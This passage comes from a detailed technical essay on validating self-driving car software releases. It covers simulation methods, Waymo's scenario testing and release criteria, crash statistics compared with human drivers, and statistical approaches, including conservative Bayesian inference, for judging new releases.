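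Replay can also hide a danger. Suppose the old release crept into a junction and an oncoming driver slowed down for it. The new release waits at the line, then turns suddenly. The turn looks safe in replay because the oncoming car slows down as it did in the recording, but on the road its driver would have had no reason to slow.

The camera images also become wrong, because they show the view from the recorded car's position. Testers can avoid this by scoring the path that the software proposes at each recorded moment without letting it drive. According to *WorldOcc* (2026), these "open-loop" scores are efficient to compute but correlate poorly with results from simulations in which the software controls the car.

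### Simulated traffic and generated images

Closed-loop simulation avoids these problems because the simulated traffic and sensor data respond to what the car does. Engineers therefore need a model of how people react and a way to generate the images.

Developers train the simulated drivers on recorded traffic. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) tests such drivers in 288 difficult six-second scenes, comparing 1,715 simulated vehicles with the recorded ones on measures such as time to collision and maximum acceleration. A close match shows that the simulated drivers behave realistically overall, but it doesn't show that they would react realistically to a manoeuvre no recorded car made.

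To produce camera images for a simulation, engineers can reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D and render it from other positions. This method fails when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the cameras never captured what would be visible from there. A learned world model avoids this problem by generating each new image from the previous ones and the car's movement.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Engineers can change the weather, add road users or request events that the fleet would almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant. Waymo gives no figures for how closely the output matches real sensor data, and a simulated object that looks right to a person could still have the wrong lidar reflections.

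World models also tend to drift. They learn to continue from real images, but in a long simulation they have to continue from their own output, so small errors build up. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies: training the model on its own long sequences, and anchoring it to a 3D scene built from real observations. The model's training data includes 5.4 million samples of driving but only about 78,000 of unusual physical events, such as collisions, which matter most in a safety test.

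Speed is another constraint. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports generating four frames a second for a seven-camera car, using two graphics processors. If the car's cameras took 10 images a second, simulating an hour of driving would take two and a half hours. *FlowSim* (Wu, 2026) skips the images and predicts the internal numbers that the driving network would have computed from them. This is efficient, but it leaves the network's perception untested. Retraining the driving network can also change what those numbers mean, so engineers would probably have to retrain the simulator for each release.

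### Waymo's scenario library

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so developers also maintain libraries of dangerous situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the library Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It had over 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as jumping out of the back of a delivery truck. Test drivers act out many of these on a closed track. Engineers then turn the sensor recordings into simulations, sometimes changing positions or speeds to make the conflict more urgent.

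The benchmark is a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. In each scenario, engineers simulate the model braking and swerving in each direction, and count only the best outcome. Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each of 35 groups of scenarios. It must also meet this standard for all vehicle conflicts together, and for all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report on one release, which met the standard.

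The collision count excludes cases where another vehicle hits only the rear of the car, or hits it while it is stationary. The test also leaves out any further crash that an evasive manoeuvre might cause. A release that braked too readily could therefore score well on this test while making crashes behind it more likely, so Waymo needs other tests for unnecessary braking.

In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Reviewers found that it braked early and hard where the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the group still met the standard, did no further testing. Their reasoning is plausible, but the case shows that reviewers have to decide whether a worse score is a regression, and these reviewers work for a company that wants to release the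 software.

Waymo checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track before each start of driverless operation. The track tests use the same software, with soft dummies because crashing into another car would be too dangerous. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one. Because the first condition compares totals, a false collision in one scenario could offset a missed one in another. The track tests also cover only about 0.5% of the scenario library.

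### Waymo's software in 72 fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and reconstructed those with enough records. They then reran the crashes in simulation, replacing the human drivers with Waymo's software one at a time. After excluding motorcycles, heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and other unsuitable cases, they had 91 simulations of 72 crashes. An "initiator" made the unexpected move that led to the crash, and a "responder" had to react to it.

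| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In one of the cases that became less severe, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29% to 12%. As a good precaution, the team ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

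The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because many of the original drivers had run a red light or drifted out of their lane, and the software could avoid those crashes simply by driving normally. The comparison is also only with people who had failed to prevent a fatal crash. Kusano and colleagues report that the attentive-driver model would have prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk for responders in reconstructed fatal crashes.

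The police records often didn't show what other traffic was nearby, so a van that blocked the view in the real crash might be missing from the simulation. The set also contains only crashes by human drivers, so it can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make. The study is good evidence that one release could handle many common causes of fatal crashes. Developers would have to rerun the simulations for a later release, and by then they might have used those crashes to improve it.

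### Making rare events common

Testers can reduce the miles they need by making dangerous events more frequent in simulation, then correcting the estimated crash rate for the added frequency. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the software crashes in one in ten of these cases. Its true crash rate from cut-ins is then one per million miles. To estimate that rate to within about 30%, with 90% confidence, a tester needs about 30 crashes, because (1.645 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 30. Observing that many would take about 30 million miles if cut-ins occurred at their normal frequency.

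Now suppose the simulator makes the dangerous cut-in 1,000 times as common. The software crashes about once every 1,000 miles, so the tester needs only 30,000 miles. Each crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash:

$$\frac{30 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}}{30{,}000 \text{ miles}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ miles}}$$

This method, called importance sampling, weights each simulated event by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test.

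Real traffic is harder because a crash may depend on a long sequence of moves by several cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when one nearby car should make a dangerous move, while the other cars behaved as in recorded traffic. Most moments in traffic are harmless and provide no information about crashes, so the team removed over 99% of the time steps from the network's training data.

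| Experiment | Tests needed with normal traffic | Tests needed with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests on the simulated highway with normal traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed with those from the normal-traffic tests, which is strong evidence that the correction works within that simulator. The same trained traffic, unchanged, gave an accurate result for a second driving model, so engineers might be able to reuse it for a new release.

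A real Lincoln drove on the tracks among virtual cars, which its cameras and lidar could not detect. The experiment therefore tested how the car responded to traffic, but not whether it would have detected that traffic. The method also varied only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, leaving out weather and many other factors.

The test can also fail to detect new kinds of failure. Suppose retraining leaves the response to cut-ins unchanged but makes the software miss fallen ladders, which causes one more crash every million miles and doubles the true crash rate. If the test makes only cut-ins more common, its 30,000 miles have about a 3% chance of including a ladder crash, so it will probably still give the old rate.

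The dangerous moves must also be realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, whereas two other scenario generators mostly make drivers accelerate. If real drivers rarely behave like that, the simulated crashes are weak evidence of how safe the software is on the road.

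### Silent running

A developer can also run a whole release in shadow mode while the old release or a person drives. comma.ai did this with one component, openpilot's steering-delay estimator. The new software runs on the car's own computer and processes real sensor data from current roads. Engineers can count how often the two releases disagree and look for missed objects.

Silent running has the same flaw as replay. If the new release would have changed lanes but the current release does not, the car stays in its lane, and nobody finds out what would have happened after the change. Engineers can continue the scene from the moment of disagreement in a closed-loop simulator, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

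### How Waymo approves a release

The twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025 bring these tests together:

| Criterion | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and reduced risks that exceed the target |
| Cybersecurity | The company has assessed how easily attackers could exploit known weaknesses and what harm they could do |
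| Verification and validation | Each requirement has passed its tests, or reviewers have assessed the remaining risk |
| Collision avoidance | The software scores well enough against the attentive-driver model in each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, compare acceptably with a human benchmark and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and strandings stay within target rates |
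| Rules of the road | The software meets minimum scores and targets for obeying traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Evidence from all the tests shows acceptable behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | The tests cover foreseeable situations with high injury potential, and engineers consider how often they still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Engineers have assessed the worst plausible result of each bug and dealt with every bug in scope |
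| Risk management | The company tracks risks above "very low" and resolves them on time |
| Field safety | Staff monitor the service for new dangers and can suspend it |

Some of these criteria cover how the car drives, and others cover whether staff have finished their work. Reviewers combine them by judgement because Waymo has no formula that adds all the risks together. A single failed measure seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked deployments. The specialists in charge of each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board makes the final decision.

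Reviewers may also use road data from earlier releases if it "remains behaviorally relevant". Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in such data depends on how much the software has changed, but they give no rule for deciding when old data is no longer relevant. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the criteria before "safety-relevant" software updates and before it enters new areas or introduces new vehicles. Someone has to decide which updates are safety-relevant, and it would be hard to justify excluding retraining of the driving model.

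Other developers disclose less, or different things. Favarò and colleagues mention that Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, has published the structure and topics of its safety case. They also cite a framework from Gatik, another truck developer, for checking its safety case. Comma.ai publishes much of its code. The published excerpts from Wayve's safety case mostly describe processes. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a developer's closed-loop testing and reports that its road testers noticed better driving, but gives no numbers from the road tests. Since Waymo doesn't publish its passing thresholds either, outsiders can't tell which company has the strictest standard.

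### Staged rollout

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it can limit the number of miles driven with it, divide those miles between cities, exclude conditions such as dense fog and expand the rollout in stages. Staff then check whether the cars perform as the tests predicted.

Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first works well for finding common problems. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and 5% of those miles use the new release. If the release brakes unnecessarily once every 1,000 miles, staff will have about 200 cases after a week. But a severe failure that happens once every million miles has only about an 18% chance of appearing in that week's 200,000 miles. The small first stage still limits the harm from such a failure, since fewer cars run the faulty release before the company detects the problem.

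### Whether simulation predicts road results

A simulator can miss failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence, or report failures that would not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. About three-quarters tried to reduce the differences. Only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy, driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Even those measures don't show which differences would change a test from a pass to a fail.

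*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) provides a partial check of a simulator by comparing a driving model's output on real images with its output on the simulator's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to stop or go agreed in 99% of frames. This is close, but the model makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so disagreements would occur about every 53 seconds if they were spread evenly. A disagreement about whether to stop for a pedestrian would be serious, even if most are harmless.

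Running the same tests in simulation and on public roads would be a more direct check, but this is difficult. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that testers cannot make the same people and vehicles behave identically in every test at a real junction, and that controlling the traffic could endanger other road users.

### Missing scenarios and familiar tests

Kusano and colleagues checked Waymo's scenario library against 419 simulated collisions, based on moments when a safety driver had taken over. The library didn't cover 106 of them, about a quarter. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added new scenarios, but the result suggests that even a library of thousands of scenarios can miss events that occur in ordinary road testing. A second check with new events would show whether the uncovered share was falling.

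Developers can also fit their software to the tests, so the International Transport Forum wants authorities to keep updating and randomising scenarios. Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed set because it lets them compare releases. Both arguments are sound, so a developer could use a fixed set to look for regressions and a fresh, hidden set to estimate how well the software handles unfamiliar situations.

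Software can become fitted to its test scenarios even if nobody intends to cheat. Waymo's engineers can use the scenario library to try out individual changes during development. If they keep the changes that raise the score, the score will gradually become a less independent measure of safety.

Developers can miss mistakes in driving software if they train and test it in the same learned simulator. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that one learned model can now be used for both. Suppose simulated pedestrians always step back when a car approaches. The software could learn to keep going, and a test in the same simulator would show no collisions. A separately developed simulator would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

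### A regression behind a better average

Suppose a company simulates 10 million miles with each of two releases and gets these invented results:

| Type of collision | Release n | Release n+1 | Chance of serious injury per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle | 70 | 50 | 1% |
| With a pedestrian in daylight | 26 | 16 | 10% |
| With a pedestrian at night | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Total | 100 | 74 | |

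The total falls by 26%. Collisions with pedestrians fall from 30 to 24, so a separate score for pedestrians improves too. But collisions with pedestrians at night double, and the expected number of serious injuries rises from 5.3 to 6.1.

A separate measure of serious injuries would reveal this regression. But if the chance of serious injury at night were 20% instead of 50%, expected serious injuries would fall from 4.1 to 3.7. Every overall measure would then improve, even though people who walk at night would face twice the risk of being hit. For this reason, the International Transport Forum recommends looking at how risk shifts between groups.

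Even a reviewer who looks at the night-time figures might dismiss the change as chance. If both releases were equally likely to cause each of the 12 night-time collisions, the new one would have eight or more about 19% of the time. Engineers can get a clearer answer by simulating many more night-time encounters and correcting for how rare they are. They can also run both releases on the same scenarios and examine every case that the old release passed and the new one failed. This would reveal individual regressions even if nobody counted night-time pedestrians separately, but only if the scenarios included such pedestrians.

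## Crash statistics from public roads

Crash statistics come from real cars driving among real people, so they don't depend on how realistic a simulator is, and they include dangers that no scenario designer thought of. But fatal crashes are so rare that a company may change its software many times before it has enough data to estimate the rate of deaths reliably.

### Three divided by the miles

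Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

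The 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, used this reasoning to ask how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer was

$$\frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

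without a death. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years.

A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, while one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, but criticises such models for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The calculation for zero deaths doesn't use that approximation.

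The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That changes the required distance to 291 million miles. Using the 2024 US death rate of about 1.20 per 100 million miles, it would be 250 million. With any of these corrections, the requirement is still hundreds of millions of miles.

### What one release can prove

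The 275 million miles must all be driven at the same fatal-crash rate, and a new release may change that rate. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June. That is 50.7 million miles in 13 weeks, or 3.9 million a week. The table shows what could be proved about a release from its own miles if the whole fleet used it and nobody died.

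| Time in service | Miles | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7.8 million | 38 | 35 times |
| 6 weeks | 23.4 million | 12.8 | 12 times |
| 13 weeks | 50.7 million | 5.9 | 5.4 times |
| 16 months | 275 million | 1.09 | Equal |

The release's own record of six weeks without a death therefore can't rule out that the car is twelve times as deadly as a human driver, though this doesn't make such a car likely.

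How long each release stays in service is harder to establish, because Waymo's safety figures combine the miles from all its releases. A release that ran on the whole fleet for ten weeks would cover about 39 million miles, enough for an upper bound of 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles. During a staged rollout, only some cars run the new software, so a release covers fewer miles in the same time and the upper bound is higher.

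Less severe crashes are more informative because they are more common. Where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death, or about five in 23.4 million miles. If a release has no such crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its rate is 0.13 per million miles, clearly below the human rate. With one such crash, the bound is 0.20, just below the human rate.

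Six weeks of driving can be enough to show that a release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do. Showing that it is no worse than the previous release is harder. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. A new release with three times that rate would still have a 46% chance of going six weeks without a serious crash.

Crashes that set off an airbag give a better warning. At Waymo's usual rate, about seven happen in six weeks. If staff investigated whenever a release had 12 such crashes, an unchanged release would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time. A release that doubled the rate would trigger an investigation about 70% of the time, so even a doubling could go unnoticed for the whole life of a release.

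### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and compares them with police records of human crashes in the same areas. These are the results over 271.3 million driverless miles:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
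| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crash counts, which were about 3, 80 and 183 according to the published figures. They do not account for errors in the benchmark, which could matter more than chance.

These totals count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the car was validly parked. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark and those with pedestrians 93% below, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, almost half.

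Some of the city results are much weaker evidence than they appear. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. At the average human rate, drivers would have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, the human rate predicts about ten serious crashes and Waymo had none, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

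An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

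Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 68% reduction is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance variation, the true figure could be between about 60% and 76%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues also report that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

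Insurance claims offer a different check, because they show when somebody held the car responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A follow-up study covered 25.3 million miles:

| Human benchmark | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
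|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the newest cars | 86% | 90% |

Waymo reports that all four differences were statistically significant. The second row compares Waymo with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, such as automatic emergency braking. The gap barely shrinks, so newer equipment alone doesn't explain Waymo's advantage. The fleet now drives 25 million miles in about six and a half weeks, so insurers could in principle repeat the study for roughly a single software release. They would still have to wait for people to file their claims.

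### Disputes over the comparison

The most common objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. This is a fair reply if the question is how Waymo affects existing roads. The large gap between Waymo and the average driver also weakens the objection, because sober, attentive drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes to match Waymo.

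Under-reporting, by contrast, makes human drivers look safer than they are, because people often don't tell the police about a crash, while a robotaxi company has sensors that record it and a legal reason to report it. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries to compensate. Waymo applies this national estimate to five cities, though it acknowledges that reporting may vary between places. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the results are at least as good.

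Critics can also mistakenly compare different units. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. They have had one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, so the human rate must also be based on vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by miles driven would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

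Differences in where the cars drive are harder to handle. Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and Waymo's cars spend more time in some districts than others, so the company weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and it can't account for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Night driving is riskier, so the comparison is biased in favour of whichever group, Waymo's cars or human drivers, does a smaller share of its driving at night.

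Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the method. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The results are compatible because IIHS included crashes without injuries and used regional mileage, but the 90% figure alone would be a poor summary of both. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, from a small sample.

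An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, but this probably explains little of the drop in injury crashes, because airbag crashes are down by as much. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its injury count includes people outside the car.

Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies, and the company profits from good results. But journals have reviewed the methods, and Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations. IIHS had no part in Waymo's analysis and also found a large reduction, though it had to use Waymo's mileage, which nobody else records. Waymo would have had to overstate its driverless miles about threefold to show a 68% reduction if there had been none, but a smaller error would be harder to notice.

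It isn't yet clear how Waymo's rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths and contains three crashes, so anywhere from none to all three may have been fatal. Over 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the rate would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none were fatal, 1.75 if one was and 2.86 if all three were. Even the lowest of these is slightly above RAND's standard of 1.09, which is based on all American roads, including freeways and rural roads unlike the streets in Waymo's comparison.

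### Crashes without miles

No similar calculation is possible for Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far they drove or whether a human was at the wheel. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The study counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but these counts can't show which company was safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash, that several reports may describe the same incident, and that some companies have better access than others to information about their crashes.

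The same finding applies to Tesla. Crash figures for its supervised driver assistance don't show how safely the software drives alone, because they measure the system and the human together. A supervised car may have few crashes because the software is good or because the driver keeps intervening. Chinese operators such as Baidu run most of their cars outside the American reporting system, so NHTSA's data don't show how often those cars crash in China. To rank Waymo, Tesla and Baidu, an outsider would need driverless miles by city from all three, and crash reports that used the same definitions.

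*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections, which doesn't require the missing mileage. This works for every company that reports to NHTSA. But the mix would stay the same if a company halved or doubled its crashes of every type.

Another substitute is the disengagement rate, which measures how often a human test driver takes over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why this is a bad measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to and sometimes miss a danger. As with driver assistance, better software may also make them less watchful, so the rate can fall partly because they fail to take over when they should. Publishing the rate also gives companies a reason to lower it without making the car safer.

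### When old miles count for new software

Waymo's 271 million miles cover every release since its driverless service began. The company defends this by noting that splitting the data makes each part less conclusive, and that safety researchers routinely group several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Recent miles also make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, in its release review.

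That is reasonable if the question is how many injuries the service has prevented so far, since a crash prevented by an old release still counts. It is less helpful to someone about to get into a car with new software. Suppose Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled between April and June 2026. The overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 79%, a change most readers would not have noticed.

Subtracting one cumulative total from the next gives a better view of recent performance. By the end of March, Waymo had 47 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes. The June figures also imply three, so Waymo apparently had no new serious crashes in the 50.7 million miles it drove that quarter. Human drivers would have had around ten over the same distance. The upper bound for the quarter is 0.06 per million miles, less than a third of the human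 rate. This is good evidence about recent software, although the quarter may have included several releases, and Waymo doesn't count a serious crash until it has the police report.

Pooling crash records across releases is safe when an assessor knows that the newer release is at least as good as the older one, because any error from including the older record is then on the side of caution. A long run of improvements doesn't establish that the newest release is at least as good. Zhao and colleagues point out that some updates can make things worse even when the overall trend is upward, and the latest update is the one that matters to a passenger. After a harmful update, a model fitted to the trend would keep predicting improvement until crashes occurred.

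### Giving an earlier release partial credit

Most assessors will be fairly sure, but not certain, that a new release is no worse than the previous one. Bayesian inference can express this as a prior, a stated degree of belief that is then updated with evidence. But a full prior requires a probability for every possible crash rate, and nobody has good grounds for such detail. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method then finds the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

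Take a single release first. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road driving, that the car's fatality rate ε is a hundredth of the human rate p. The worst case for the other 10% is a car only just worse than human drivers, because that car is the hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

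An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The driving only has to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Because the required mileage depends so heavily on the prior, the prior needs support from evidence other than road mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional means. That support is weaker if retraining also changes the monitor, as it may at Waymo.

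Now suppose release A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company replaces it with release B. The extra miles that B needs for 95% confidence depend on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death | Time at Waymo's current mileage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 10 months |

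One percentage point of doubt about whether B is at least as safe as A adds five weeks of driving. With 20 points of doubt, B needs more miles than A did, even though the assessor knows more about B than about a completely new car. This happens because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that A was very safe, but for B has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A.

A longer record for A can help up to a point. If the assessor is 99% sure about B, about 93 million clean miles from A are enough and B needs none of its own. If that confidence is below about 96%, no record for A is long enough by itself. Someone who sees more than a 5% chance that the update made the car dangerous can't be 95% sure that it is safe. The regression tests before release therefore have to supply most of this confidence, and it is hard to see how a company could show that its tests justify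 99% instead of 80%.

These results assume that each release has a constant death rate, that miles are independent, and that neither release has had a death. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) attempts to drop the independence assumption. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single release that has had one death needs about 1.6 billion miles in total instead of 69 million. Part of that increase comes from the method's extreme caution, since the worst-case prior now assumes that an acceptable car would almost never have had the crash.

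Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study a similar replacement in systems such as nuclear shutdown software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They assume the new system does the same job in the same environment, and that the tests resemble real use. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure the old system fails at most once per 1,000 demands, and 90% sure the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case expected failure probability is 11%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it falls to 0.104%. It never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor claimed only that the old system fails at most once per 1,000 demands.

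They also warn against using the beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one, a shortcut that only looks cautious. In one of their examples, the new system passes 100,000 tests, and the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. The shortcut gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, but the true worst case is 26 in a million. The shortcut doesn't account for the possibility that an improvement turns a system bad enough to fail the tests into one just good enough to pass them.

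The same methods apply when the software stays fixed and the roads change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer, with an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. That ratio applies only to the beliefs in the example, but it illustrates how old evidence can count in part, rather than fully or not at all. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

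### Confidence in the next few weeks

A company may only need to know that each release will probably get through its few weeks in service without a disaster, rather than know the release's lifetime death rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to make this more modest claim.

Their simplest version starts with a probability P that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose the fleet has driven some distance without a mishap and wants to drive k times as far again. If x is the chance that a faulty car would have survived the past driving, the chance of no mishap in the future driving is

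$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would already have caused one, and a fault that causes them very rarely will probably cause none in the next stretch either. The lowest result therefore comes from a fault between these extremes. For k = 1 and P = 82%, that fault had about an even chance of causing no mishaps so far, and the result is 95%.

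With P = 92%, k rises to 5. For a fleet of constant size, one week without a mishap then supports 95% confidence that the next five weeks will also pass without one, which would cover the rest of a six-week release. A growing fleet drives the same number of future miles in less time, so the confidence covers a shorter period. If the fleet began at zero and adds cars at a steady rate, one year without a mishap supports the same confidence for about another year and a half, instead of five years.

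This looks well suited to software that changes often, but the assessor has to justify the 92% again for each release. The calculation also assumes that the car and its use don't change during the period, and that past trips are a fair sample of future ones, which one test car's summer trips would not be for a whole fleet in winter. Bishop and colleagues think a belief in faultless software is plausible for a vehicle with a simple job on a closed site, such as a mine, but not for a car on public roads. For the car, they would replace it with a belief that the failure rate is very small, which works only for a short early period. Mishap-free driving by earlier releases can also count, provided the company has convincingly shown that its updates did not reduce safety.

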